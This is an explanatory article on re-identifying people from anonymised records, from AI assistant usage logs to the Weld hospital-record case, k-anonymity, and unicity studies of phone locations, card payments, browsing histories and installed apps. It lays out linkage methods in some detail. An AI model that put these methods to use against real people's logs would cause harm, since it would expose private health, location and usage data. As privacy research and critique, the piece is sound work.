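# Re-identifying users from anonymised AI assistant logs: what the uniqueness of behavioural traces shows

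## Usage logs, quasi-identifiers and linkage by demographic facts

Re-identification means linking a record to a real person after the name has been removed. Hospitals, insurers and census offices have long released records about individuals without their names, and researchers have repeatedly restored the names by comparing those records with other sources. Companies that run AI assistants now keep similar records, called usage logs, which contain each user's conversations and metadata such as the time, device, model and features used. Companies analyse these logs, share or publish parts of them and train new models on them, often after removing names and email addresses.

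Studies of phone locations, card payments and lists of installed apps have found that a few known facts about a person often fit only one record in a large dataset, a property researchers call unicity. For assistant logs, too, the question is whether an outsider already knows enough about a user to find that user's record and be sure it is the right one. The best-documented attempts to re-identify people in older kinds of data needed only date of birth, postcode and sex, and much of the field's vocabulary developed around them.

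### The fields of a log record

Suppose a violin teacher in Uruguay asks an assistant for help with a letter. The service might store a record like this invented one:

| Field | Value | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | 7f3a91c2 | Nothing alone, but it ties all of her records together |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 06:42 | When she is awake and working |
| Client | Android app, version 4.18 | Her type of phone |
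| Language | Icelandic | Probable origin |
| Country | Uruguay | Where she lives or is travelling |
| Model | The provider's largest model | Perhaps that she pays for a subscription |
| Tools called | File reader, web search | Her habits of use |
| Text | "Shorten this letter to my violin pupils' parents about the new studio." | Her occupation and plans, and possibly names |

A direct identifier is a field that identifies a person by itself, such as a name, email address or phone number. None of the first seven fields is a direct identifier. The user ID points to a separate account record, which contains the teacher's name and email address. The text field can contain any direct identifier, because people paste in signatures, addresses and whole CVs.

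Language and country are quasi-identifiers, meaning that neither identifies a person alone but the two together can. Several hundred thousand people speak Icelandic and more than three million live in Uruguay, but very few Icelandic speakers live in Uruguay. The time, client and tools recorded in a log also narrow down who the user could be, though each does so less than language or country.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, defines de-identified data as data whose explicit (direct) identifiers have been removed, generalised or replaced, and says it is a common mistake to think such data is anonymous. According to Scientific American's *"Anonymous" Data Won't Protect Your Identity*, data brokers typically delete names and social security numbers, and sometimes also add random noise or replace an exact birth date with a span of several months. The ordinary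 treatment of the teacher's record would cut the link to her account and replace the user ID with a random code or a hash (a scrambled string computed from the original ID).

If all of a user's records receive the same code, that code is still a persistent user ID. The log is then pseudonymised, meaning that somebody with additional information could still attribute the records to that user. Anonymised data should meet a stricter test, that nobody can identify a person in it by any means reasonably likely to be used, though companies often apply the word to data that would fail. The persistent code matters because it keeps all of one user's records together as a trace. Three hundred records under one code show a working week, a holiday and a change of phone, which a single record could not. A feature-level trace excludes the conversation text and contains only which functions the user called,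 when and on what client.

### Unique, singled out, named

A unique record, a singled-out record and a named person are different things, though writers on privacy often conflate them. A record is unique when no other record in the dataset has the same values in the fields being compared. If only one user ID in the log has Icelandic as its language and Uruguay as its country, that ID's trace is unique on those two fields. Uniqueness is a property of the dataset, so a record can be unique without anyone attacking the data, and it can stop being unique when more records are added.

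An analyst singles out a user by isolating her trace. For example, an analyst could follow the trace of 7f3a91c2 for a year and learn a good deal about her without ever finding out who she is.

To name her, an attacker needs what the literature calls auxiliary information, which is something they know about her from elsewhere and can also find in the log. A pupil's parent who knows that the violin teacher is Icelandic and that she uses this assistant has enough information to try. The parent may still be wrong, because the company may have released logs from only a sample of its users, and the one Icelandic speaker in that sample may be someone else.

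The candidate pool, which biometrics researchers call a gallery, is the set of people among whom an attacker must find the target. An anonymity set is a group of records in the pool that look the same given what the attacker knows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) measures success by correctness, the average share of people whom an attacker matches to the right record, including by lucky guesses. In a pool of ten records where six are unique and four look alike, uniqueness is 60%. Correctness is 70%, because an attacker who guesses among the four will be right a quarter of the time.

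The same paper calls attacks "exact matching" when the known facts are a fixed set of fields with the same values in both sources. The best-known example of exact matching is Latanya Sweeney's work.

### The Massachusetts hospital data and the Cambridge voter list

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, held data on about 135,000 employees and their families, with nearly a hundred fields for each medical encounter. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney, then a computer science graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter registration list for twenty dollars.

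The insurance file had diagnoses, procedures and medication but no names. Anyone could join it to the voter list, which had names and addresses, because both included ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the voter list had his birth date, that three of them were men, and that Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his five-digit ZIP code. A hospital record with his ZIP code, birth date and sex therefore appeared to be his.

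In a 2000 working paper, Sweeney used 1990 census data to estimate how many other people the same three facts would expose. She estimated that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, were probably unique in their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The estimate was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

### The arithmetic of three ordinary facts

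The size of these figures surprises most people, but a short calculation makes them plausible. A year has 365 days, most people alive were born within the last 80 years, and the records use two sexes. That gives 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. Take a ZIP code with 10,000 residents and spread them evenly over the combinations. Each of the other 9,999 residents has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given person's combination, so the chance that none of them does is

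(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ exp(−10,000/58,400) ≈ 84%.

The share of residents who are unique depends on the ratio of people to combinations. With 25,000 residents and 56,940 combinations, the same calculation gives about 64%, a figure that appears in the comments under a post on John D. Cook's blog. If there were as many residents as combinations, 37% would be unique.

Real populations are not spread evenly across ages. If half of the 10,000 residents are students within a four-year age band, those 5,000 people share only 4 × 365 × 2 = 2,920 combinations of birth date and sex, and 18% of them are unique. The other 5,000 residents share 55,480 combinations, and 91% of these people are unique. The average falls from 84% with an even spread to 55%, but a pensioner in the same ZIP code becomes easier to find. An average for a whole country does not show such differences between groups.

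Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, did the calculation with real ages, using the 2000 census counts of men and women of each age in each of 33,233 ZIP code areas. He assumed only that births are spread evenly over the days of the year. The probability that a person in a group of *n* people of the same sex, age and ZIP code shares a birthday with none of the others is then (364/365)^(n−1). Golle found that 63% of the population was unique, and 61% with the 1990 data that Sweeney had used. His figures also show that the risk falls quickly when the facts are less precise.

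| Detail of birth date, together with sex | Unique within five-digit ZIP code | Unique within county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

People who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. Sex, county and full birth date place 43.6% of the population in a group of five or fewer. The risk of re-identification is fairly flat up to age 50 and then climbs steeply. It is lowest around age 20, because of college towns.

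Golle could not explain the gap between 61% and 87% because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He guessed that the 1990 census, which gave only coarse age data by ZIP code, might be part of the reason. Sweeney's working paper contains a likelier explanation. She divided each ZIP code into age bands and counted everyone in a band as probably unique if the people did not outnumber the possible combinations. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations, so she would count a band of 4,380 people as entirely unique, although with random birthdays only about 37% of them would be. She relied on the pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that some people share a combination once people outnumber combinations, but not that everyone is unique below that point. Her rule also errs the other way, by counting nobody as unique in a band just over the limit, but by her own count most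 Americans lived in bands under it, so Golle's 63% is the better figure to use.

### Whether the match was right

Golle's percentages describe people who are unique in the whole population, but a voter list covers only part of it. Barth-Jones (2012) centres his critique on this gap in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, calling the assumption that such a list is complete "the myth of the perfect population register". The Cambridge list held 54,805 people, while the city had about 99,000 residents. Residents missing from the list cannot be named through it. They also make it less certain that others have been named correctly, because a man who is the only one on the list with his birth date may share that date with an unregistered man who lives nearby.

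He then calculated the chance that no other man of Weld's age in his ZIP code shared his birthday. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there, which gives (364/365)^173, or 62%. With 150 such men, the lowest count he thought plausible, the chance is 66%. Weld was also easy to single out because he was a middle-aged man in a ZIP code full of students. Of the thousand or so 20-year-old men there, only about 6% would have had a birthday that none of the others shared, even on a perfect list.

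According to Barth-Jones, news coverage made the match convincing. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony on 18 May 1996, and newspapers had reported which hospital admitted him, which tests he had, his discharge the next day and his diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could have searched the insurance data for those facts without a voter list.

The 62% is probably too low. It is based on all 173 other men, although the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. About 35% of the city's voting-age population was missing from the list. If men of 50 registered at the average rate, some 60 unlisted men remained, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)^60, about 85%. That leaves about a 15% chance that at least one did, in which case the medical file matched to Weld could have been another man's. Someone with only the two datasets could not rule this out.

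Barth-Jones also argued that the danger had largely passed. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health insurance law, took effect in 2003, partly in response to Sweeney's work. Its "Safe Harbor" option allows only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, and those digits only where more than 20,000 people share them. Weld's three-digit area had 1.25 million residents, and according to the census, none of them was unique on birth year, sex and area. In 2011 a team working for the US health department used commercial data to try to re-identify about 15,000 patient records treated this way, and correctly identified two. Those results are strong evidence that coarse demographic fields protect people when an attacker has little other information.

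### Matching on events instead of birth dates

Critics had also complained that researchers seldom checked whether their matches were correct. Sweeney responded with experiments. In one, summarised in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013), her team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 of whom had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. She matched names to 241 of these (42%), and the project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames and variants of first names. This share is well below Golle's 63%, as expected when public records have gaps.

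Her other experiment is closer to the case of an assistant log, because the outside knowledge was about an event. State hospital databases are exempt from HIPAA, and anyone could buy a file of all 648,384 hospital stays in Washington State in 2011 for 50 dollars. The file had no names or birth dates, but it had 88 fields per stay, including the patient's age in months, sex, five-digit ZIP code, hospital, month of discharge, length of stay and diagnosis codes. For *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) searched local newspapers from 2011 for reports of people in hospital, most of them after road accidents or assaults. She found 81 people whose stays should have been in the file.

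The stories usually gave a name, an age, a home town and a cause, and often the hospital. A public records service supplied birth dates and ZIP codes. Sweeney used the month of discharge and the length of stay to estimate each admission date to within a one-month window, then checked whether the accident fell inside it. A computer searched for records that matched on every available field, dropping one or two fields if none did. She accepted a match only when exactly one record remained.

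Thirty-five of the 81 people (43%) matched a single record. Another 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none. A journalist reached eight of the 35 to check the matches, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. Eight is a small sample. If 30% of the matches had been wrong, there would still have been about a 1 in 17 chance of eight correct results. But the extra detail in each record makes such a high error rate unlikely, and Sweeney found nothing in any of the 35 that contradicted the corresponding news story. Ten of the records contained potentially sensitive information, such as drug or alcohol dependence, that had little to do with the accident.

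Sweeney points out that an employer who knows when someone was on sick leave has the same kind of information as those newspapers, and so does a curious neighbour. For a usage log, the equivalent is a colleague who saw someone open an assistant and upload a spreadsheet during a Tuesday afternoon meeting.

Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* reports that Washington State then restricted the fields she had used, and that 33 states were sharing or selling such data. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, which studied the same question using hospital data from Maine and Vermont, adds that Washington set up an application process for people who wanted the detailed version, but that many other states remained unconvinced.

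### Uniqueness in the population, estimated from a sample

Barth-Jones's objection applies to any incomplete file, and nearly every released file is incomplete. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye illustrate it in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) with an imaginary insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, but the insurer can answer that the record may belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out. The researchers set out to calculate how likely such a match is to be correct.

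Their model uses the released sample to estimate how common each value of each field is and how strongly each pair of fields is related. A Gaussian copula, a standard way to build a joint distribution from such parts, combines these into an estimate of *p*, the probability that a random member of the population has all of the target's values. In a population of *n* people, the target is unique with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). The ZIP code calculation used the same formula with a flat 1/58,400 for *p*, whereas this estimate allows for uneven spread. The team tested the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, training it on 1% samples. When the model put a record's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong on average 6.7% of the time.

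For Weld, the model gives a 58% chance that he was unique on ZIP code, birth date and sex, and a 77% chance that a match on those facts was correct. The second figure is higher because an attacker who faces two indistinguishable men still picks the right one half the time. So the reply to Barth-Jones starts by roughly agreeing with him: his own range for the chance that Weld was unique was 62% to 66%. The two sides part over what happens when a file has more fields. Add Weld's number of children, which was five, and the chance of a correct match rises to 99.8%. With 15 demographic fields, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. (The abstract extends this figure to Americans in general, but the calculation was for the one state.)

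Incompleteness therefore gives little protection to a file with many fields. Other parts of Barth-Jones's argument still hold. The attacker has to know the 15 facts, and the file has to record them in the same form. They may not match, because people move house, clerks mistype and two databases may code the same thing differently. The model also assumes that the released records are a random sample of the population, or that someone has corrected for the bias. The users of an AI assistant are not a random sample of a country's residents, so an estimate for them would need population figures from another source.

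### k-anonymity and the cost of many fields

A data holder can try to protect people by releasing a table with no rare combinations of quasi-identifier values. Under the standard definition, from Sweeney's 2002 paper, a table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of these values in it occurs at least *k* times, so that each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on those values. The holder achieves this by generalising values, for instance from a birth date to a birth year, and by suppressing those that still make a record too rare.

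Latanya Sweeney's worked example of *k*-anonymity lists 11 patients by race, year of birth, sex and a ZIP code with the last digit masked, with *k* equal to 2. Two black men born in 1965 share one combination. One was short of breath and the other had chest pain, so somebody who knows one of them cannot tell which record is his. The rule gives less protection to two black women born in 1965 who also share a combination, because both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a certain woman is one of the two learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

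The method also assumes, as Sweeney states, that the data holder can tell which fields outsiders might know. That is reasonable with a hospital file and a voter list. With a usage log, one outsider may know when the target was online, another which phone she uses and a third what letter she was drafting, so nearly every field could be a quasi-identifier.

Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculated how many people share a combination of values when the holder blurs every field so heavily that each published range covers half of all the records. An age, for example, becomes "older than the median" or "younger than the median". With *d* independent fields, a given combination of ranges covers a fraction (1/2)^d of the records. In a table of 300 million people, roughly the US population, 20 fields still leave an average of nearly 300 people per combination.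 At 28 fields the average is about one, and a combination that contains anybody has a 46% chance of containing a second person. At 35 fields that chance is 0.4%. A table of six billion people, the world's population at the time, reaches the same averages with only four or five more fields.

The holder can either suppress most of the data or give up the anonymity, and blurring the fields further would leave nothing to analyse. Real fields are correlated, which weakens the result somewhat, but Aggarwal reports that a very large fraction of records still broke the rule when he allowed for correlation. He also considered merging each record with its nearest neighbours. With many fields, however, the nearest record is almost as far away as the farthest, so merging a record with its neighbours erases most of what distinguished them.

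A usage log quickly reaches thirty fields. A daily record of whether the violin teacher opened the assistant has about that many after one month. If every user decided by coin toss each morning, all 2^30 possible patterns, about a billion, would be equally likely. People have routines, so real patterns vary far less, and only measurements on real traces can show how much less.

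## Unicity: how few points single out a behavioural trace

Phone companies, card issuers and websites keep a list of events for each customer and add to it daily, whereas a hospital file has a fixed set of fields with one value in each. An event usually combines a place, a shop or a site with a time, and researchers call that combination a point.

A network with 3,000 antennas that logs its customers' positions every hour for 30 days has 3,000 × 24 × 30 = 2.16 million possible points, compared with 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. The attacker's knowledge is also harder to foresee. Anyone attacking a hospital file needs particular facts, such as a date of birth, but an attacker can use any few points from a trace, and a trace of 100 points contains about 3.9 million different sets of four. Unicity is a way to measure how many points the attacker needs.

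### The procedure, worked by hand

To measure unicity at *p* points, a researcher picks a user from the dataset, draws *p* points at random from that user's trace and counts the traces that contain all of them. The user's own trace always matches, so a count of one means the points single the user out. The researcher repeats this for many users, and unicity is the share of draws with a count of one.

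Here is an invented dataset of five users with three points each:

| User | First point | Second point | Third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bakery, Monday | Station, Tuesday | Dentist, Thursday |
| B | Bakery, Monday | Station, Tuesday | Gym, Wednesday |
| C | Bakery, Monday | Gym, Wednesday | Market, Saturday |
| D | Bakery, Monday | Station, Tuesday | Gym, Wednesday |
| E | Station, Tuesday | Theatre, Friday | Market, Saturday |

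With one known point there are 15 possible draws, three per user. Only A's dentist appointment and E's theatre visit occur in a single trace, so unicity is 2/15, or 13%.

Each user also has three pairs of points, which again makes 15 draws. Seven of these pairs fit only one trace: A's two pairs that include the dentist, two of C's pairs and all three of E's. Unicity at two points is therefore 47%. User C has no unusual events. Three people went to the gym on Wednesday and two went to the market on Saturday, but only C did both.

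With all three points known, A, C and E are unique, so unicity reaches 60%. It can't go higher because B and D have identical traces.

### Phone locations

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) applied this idea to fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each point placed a phone in the area of one antenna during one hour. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

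The figure varies considerably between datasets. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015) repeated the test on 4.57 million phone users in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. Four points singled out about 75% of them, and with more points the share levelled off near 80%. The records covered only 34 days and gave a location only when someone made or received a call. Many users probably had so few points that an attacker would soon have used them all, much as with B and D in the table.

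In some datasets, fewer than four points are enough to single out nearly everyone. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined a published dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan and found a unicity of about 13% with one point, 97% with two and almost 100% with three. The survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) also describes datasets in which two random points singled out every user. The number of points needed depends on how often a system records each person, how precisely it does so and how many other people are in the data.

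Unicity also depends on which points the attacker knows. In a second test by Yin and colleagues, the attacker knew a person's most visited places but not when they went there. Among people who made or received at least one call a day on average, the top place singled out almost nobody, the top two singled out 17%, and the top three 49%. The top two are usually home and work, which people share with neighbours and colleagues. Knowing the order of the top two places raised the share singled out by only about five percentage points.

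### Why coarser data help so little

A data holder can publish times and places in less detail, for instance by merging neighbouring antennas or replacing hours with half-days. De Montjoye and colleagues did both and fitted a formula that relates unicity to the resolution of the data and the outside information available. They found that unicity falls approximately as the 1/10 power of the resolution. If the data become *r* times coarser, then, unicity changes by a factor of about

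r^(−1/10).

The exponent sets the speed of the decline. With an exponent of 1, data half as detailed would have half the unicity. With 1/10, halving the detail lowers unicity by only about 7%, and halving unicity takes data 2^10, or 1,024, times coarser. Starting from 95%, the rule gives these values:

| Loss of detail | Approximate unicity at four points |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 2 times coarser | 89% |
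| 10 times coarser | 75% |
| 100 times coarser | 60% |
| 1,000 times coarser | 48% |

The rows below the first are calculated from the approximate rule, so they are only a guide. A thousandfold loss of detail might mean areas of 40 antennas and windows of 25 hours. A transport planner could not find the morning rush hour in such data, but an attacker who knew four points would still single out nearly half the people.

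A simplified calculation helps explain the slow decline. If each known point fits one person in 1,000 and the points are independent, then in a population of 1.5 million, one point fits about 1,500 people, two points fit 1.5 by chance and three fit 0.0015. Doubling the width of every time window means that each point fits one person in 500, so two points fit six people by chance and three fit 0.012. The attacker makes up for the lost detail by learning one more point. Real points are not independent, because people on the same street may also work in the same office, so an attacker usually needs more of them than this calculation gives. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* also holds that de-identification methods generally do little to reduce the risk.

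### Card payments

*Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, analysed three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data came from an unnamed country in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. They included the day of each payment but not the hour, and no names or account numbers.

The paper illustrates the attack with a man called Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one customer in the data visited both places on those days, an attacker has found Scott's trace and can see all his other purchases, including what he spent. Four random points singled out 90% of customers. The paper calls these people "reidentified", but the researchers measured only whether a trace could be singled out and did not attach a name to any of them.

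Knowing the approximate price of a purchase makes the attack easier. The researchers grouped prices into wide bands, so that a payment of $15.13 fell in a band from $5 to $16. Adding the band to each point raised unicity by 22% on average. Most of that gain must come when only one, two or three points are known, since four points already bring unicity close to its maximum without prices.

Some groups were easier to single out than others. With four points, unicity was 93% for women and 89% for men, and 93% for people with high incomes and 88% for those with low incomes. How people divided their visits among shops best distinguished these groups. The differences were small compared with the overall level of unicity, and the traces of men with low incomes were still very likely to be unique.

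The researchers also tested coarser data. They grouped shops into areas of 350, replaced days with 15-day windows and kept only the approximate price. Four points then singled out fewer than 15% of customers, down from 90%, but ten points singled out more than 80%. Few strangers could learn ten of someone's purchases, but a spouse might, and so might a company with its own records of that person's shopping.

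### The dispute over the card study

*Unique in the shopping mall* concluded that coarsening alone probably could not make such data anonymous. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) replied in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* that the card researchers had used a poor anonymisation method and then blamed anonymisation in general.

Part of their case is Barth-Jones's objection to the Weld match, which applies because the 1.1 million customers were probably only part of the country's population. Barth-Jones and four colleagues had already raised it against the card study, adding that an attacker would struggle to collect the dates, shops and prices of someone's purchases. The incomplete coverage matters less if the attacker has seen Scott's card and knows which company's customers to search.

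Their objection to the persistent user ID is stronger. The attack on Scott works because a code ties his bakery visit to his restaurant visit. Without it, the attacker couldn't tell which bakery and restaurant payments belonged to the same person. Sánchez and colleagues call it "very rash" to allow such linking in a sensitive release, and HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule forbids it. But removing the code also prevents anyone from studying how individual customers behave over time.

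They also criticised how the card study coarsened its data. The study had chosen ranges in advance and applied them to each field separately. A range may contain only one person's value, and a combination of ranges may be unique even when each range contains many people's values. A *k*-anonymous method can instead fit the ranges to groups of similar records.

Sánchez and colleagues asked for the card data to test this, but the original researchers could not share them for contractual and privacy reasons. Sánchez's team instead used a public file of 3,985,166 Californian hospital discharges from 2009, with nine fields as quasi-identifiers, including age, ZIP code, hospital and length of stay. The state had already hidden some rare values, so the team filled the gaps with plausible ones. Almost 75% of the resulting records had a unique combination of values across the nine fields.

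They then sorted the records by similarity, cut the list into groups of *k* and replaced each value with its group's range. This left no unique records and gave an attacker a 1/*k* chance of guessing the right record in a group. With fixed ranges, 51 records were still unique even when each field had only two possible ranges. Grouping with *k* = 2 also lost less information than fixed ranges that each covered an eighth of a field.

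De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, dismissed this as a textbook example that bore no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data, and said such methods fail on that data. I think they have the better argument on this point. *k*-anonymity works well on a table with nine fields per hospital stay, but Aggarwal's calculation showed how quickly it fails as fields are added. Every shop and day in a card trace is in effect another field.

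Sánchez and colleagues mention a version for linked events, called *k*^m-anonymity. It requires every combination of up to *m* events that occurs in the data to occur in at least *k* traces. They did not test it, but the five-user table gives an idea of how much data would be lost. With *k* and *m* both equal to 2, a holder who protects the table only by deleting points must remove at least four of the 15. The smallest deletion removes the dentist, the theatre and both market visits, and leaves only the three most common events.

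The card study tested one crude form of coarsening, which reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew four points from 90% to below 15%. This does not establish De Montjoye and Pentland's broader claim that de-identification should no longer be considered a useful basis for policy.

### Browsing histories

Studies of web browsing define uniqueness in several ways, so their headline figures are not directly comparable. Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc (2012), in *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace*, exploited a flaw in how browsers styled visited links. Their demonstration website used it to check each visitor's browser for about 6,000 popular sites. They counted a history as unique if nobody else had exactly the same set of detected sites. An attacker in this test therefore knows the whole set, including which listed sites the person has not visited.

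Of 368,284 browsing histories collected between 2009 and 2011, 69% were unique. Among people with at least four detected sites, the share was 97%. When only the 50 most popular sites were counted, 42% of people were unique, and with 500 sites the share was 67%, almost as high as with the full list. Popular sites are useful to an attacker because each one divides the population into visitors and non-visitors, while a site with a single visitor distinguishes only that person.

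The paper also reports a figure of 94%, probably the share of distinct histories that belonged to only one person. Counting this way makes uniqueness look higher, because a history shared by hundreds of people counts only once.

The same difficulty affects *Replication* (Bird, Segall and Lopatka, 2020), in which Mozilla researchers repeated an earlier study using data from 51,977 Firefox users who had agreed to share their browsing for two separate weeks. On a list of about 10,000 popular sites, they found 48,919 distinct profiles, of which 99% were unique. The most common profile, with visits to google.com and no other site on the list, belonged to 559 users. The paper's numbers imply that about 93% of users had a unique profile. The gap is much wider for the first 100 sites on the list, where 92% of distinct profiles were unique but only about 56% of users had a unique one.

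### The same browser in another week

A browsing history that is unique one week can change by the next, so Bird and colleagues tested whether a user's profile from the first week could be matched to their profile from the second, with a week's gap between them. They compared profiles by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of their combined sites that appear in both. If someone visits 40 sites each week and 20 of them are the same, the profiles share 20 of 60 sites, and the distance is 2/3. For each first-week profile, the researchers found the nearest second-week profile and checked whether it came from the same browser.

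The main test covered the 19,263 users who had visited more than 50 domains (whole sites such as bbc.com, including all their pages). With the 100 most popular sites, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct, although more than 90% of the distinct profiles on those sites had been unique. With 10,000 sites, about half of the matches were correct. For users who had visited more than 150 domains, about 80% were correct, in a smaller pool of 1,766 users.

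When the researchers replaced sites with 281 categories of interest, like those an advertising profile might contain, 97% of distinct profiles were still unique. Yet the match was correct for only 8% of users with more than 50 domains. The matching method was simple and ignored the number and timing of visits, so a determined attacker could probably do better. But the gap is large enough to show that unicity cannot be used as an estimate of the attacker's success rate when the attacker's information comes from a different period.

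Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, used records of every site visit by 2,148 German users during October 2018 and defined a person's fingerprint as the set of domains that person visited most. With four domains in the set, 95% of fingerprints were unique. An attacker who learned a unique user's most visited domains one at a time, in random order, needed 2.45 of them on average to single that user out. The sample is small, and in a larger one two people would be more likely to share the same set, though in the study a fifth domain made up for the slight loss of uniqueness as the sample grew.

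Oliveira and colleagues also compared fingerprints from adjacent periods by splitting ten hours of browsing in half. They counted a user as re-identified if the fingerprint was the same in both halves, and report success rates of 60% for five domains, 80% for ten and 90% for 15. The rise is odd, because a longer list has more places where it could change. The result needs confirmation before anyone relies on the exact percentages. Oliveira and colleagues make no claim about whether fingerprints last for months or years.

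### What the figures take for granted

In all these datasets, a code links the events of one person, or at least of one phone, card or browser. Lists of installed apps, Netflix film ratings and pseudonymised AI assistant logs have the same structure. Each of Mozilla's codes identified a browser, so a person who browsed on two computers would have had two shorter traces, and shorter traces were harder to match.

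The events also have a long tail, meaning that a few are very common and a great many are rare. The Mozilla users visited about 660,000 domains between them, but the median user visited only 34, so the average domain had a handful of visitors. In the German data, more than 80% of people had the same favourite domain as someone else, but the two domains a person visited least were enough to single out most people. Those rare visits are less useful for recognising someone later, because the person may never return to the site.

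Unicity studies draw the known points at random from the trace itself, but what a real attacker knows depends on the source. A colleague may know that someone is at the office on Tuesdays, for example, but that also fits everyone else who was there. Random draws can therefore overstate how useful a colleague's knowledge is. They can also understate the risk, because they favour a person's most frequent events, while an attacker who can choose would look for unusual ones.

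Drawing the points from the trace also guarantees that they are correct. If an attacker has a 90% chance of being right about each point, independently, all four points are right only 66% of the time, and all ten only 35%. If someone looking for B in the five-user table correctly remembers B at the station on Tuesday but wrongly remembers B at the market on Saturday, the only trace containing both points is E's.

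## Lists of installed apps and the "four apps" result

A list of the apps on a phone has no times, places or prices, but knowing four of the apps can still be enough to single someone out. In one study, four apps chosen at random singled out about one person in five. The same study's figure of 91.2% assumes that the attacker knows each person's four rarest apps. A second study also reports that four apps can single out more than nine people in ten, but its figure of about 95% is a share of combinations of apps, not of people. Neither the 91.2% nor the 95% applies to an attacker who happens to know four apps on a typical phone.

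### Counting combinations instead of people

*On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (Achara, Acs and Castelluccia, 2015) analysed lists of apps from 54,893 Android users. Carat, a research project on battery use, collected the lists between March and October 2013 through an app that recorded which other apps were running. The researchers left out system apps, which every phone has, leaving 92,210 different apps and an average of 42 per user.

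For 98.93% of users, nobody else in the data had exactly the same list. Few attackers know a complete list, so the researchers also asked how often *K* apps are enough. They defined unicity as

(combinations of *K* apps that exactly one record contains) ÷ (combinations of *K* apps that at least one record contains).

This came to about 75% for two apps, 95% for four and 99% for six.

The studies of phone locations and card payments drew a user first and then some of that user's points. The invented table of five users in the previous section shows why this method and the formula disagree. Drawing a user first gave a unicity of 47% at two points. The formula counts each different pair of points once, however many users share it. The table contains ten different pairs. Three users share the bakery and the station, three share the bakery and the gym, and two share the station and the gym. Each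 of the other seven pairs belongs to only one user, so the formula gives a unicity of 70%, although the users are no easier to find.

In real data, the lists also differ in length, which matters much more. A user with 42 apps has 111,930 combinations of four. The longest list in the Carat data had 541 apps and so about 3.5 billion combinations, as many as 31,500 users with 42 apps each. In an extreme case, nine people might have the same four apps and a tenth person 20 other apps. Of the 4,846 different combinations, 4,845 would belong only to the tenth person, so the formula would give a unicity of 99.98%, even though an attacker who knew four of someone's apps could single out only one of the ten people.

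There are too many combinations of apps to count, so Achara and his co-authors estimated unicity from 26,492 random ones for each value of *K*. They drew each combination using a Markov chain. At every step, the chain picks a user and then *K* of that user's apps, and accepts or rejects the result so that, after enough steps, all the combinations in the data are equally likely. They found 3,000 steps to be enough. When they drew a user and then apps without the accept-or-reject step, the results for small *K* were up to 50 percentage points lower.

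A gap of that size is easy to reproduce for a single app. More than half of the 92,210 apps occur in only one record, so the formula gives a unicity above 50%. But the lists have about 54,893 × 42 = 2.3 million entries in total, and apps that occur once make up only about 2% of them, so a random app from a random person's list will almost never be unique to that person.

Achara and colleagues call the user-first method biased because it favours popular combinations of apps. They accept that it may suit some attackers, such as an advertising company whose code is mostly in popular apps. They instead assume that an attacker is equally likely to learn any combination, which they consider the most general assumption.

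This reason is unconvincing. If all combinations are equally likely, the attacker's target is nearly always someone with a very long list, because long lists contain most of the combinations. The paper also describes unicity as the probability that someone who knows *K* of a user's apps can single out that user's record, and the user-first method is the one that measures this for a typical user. The paper's claim that this method merely favours popular combinations depends on lists being of similar length, but the standard deviation of list length was 39 apps, almost as large as the mean.

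### Random apps and rarest apps

In *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues (2021) used a much larger dataset and sampled users first. The dataset covered 3,556,083 people with Sony phones in 33 countries from February 2016 to January 2017, and about 1.1 million apps. They counted an app only if the person had used it, and excluded apps made by the phone's manufacturer. People used 23 apps in an average month and 76 over the year.

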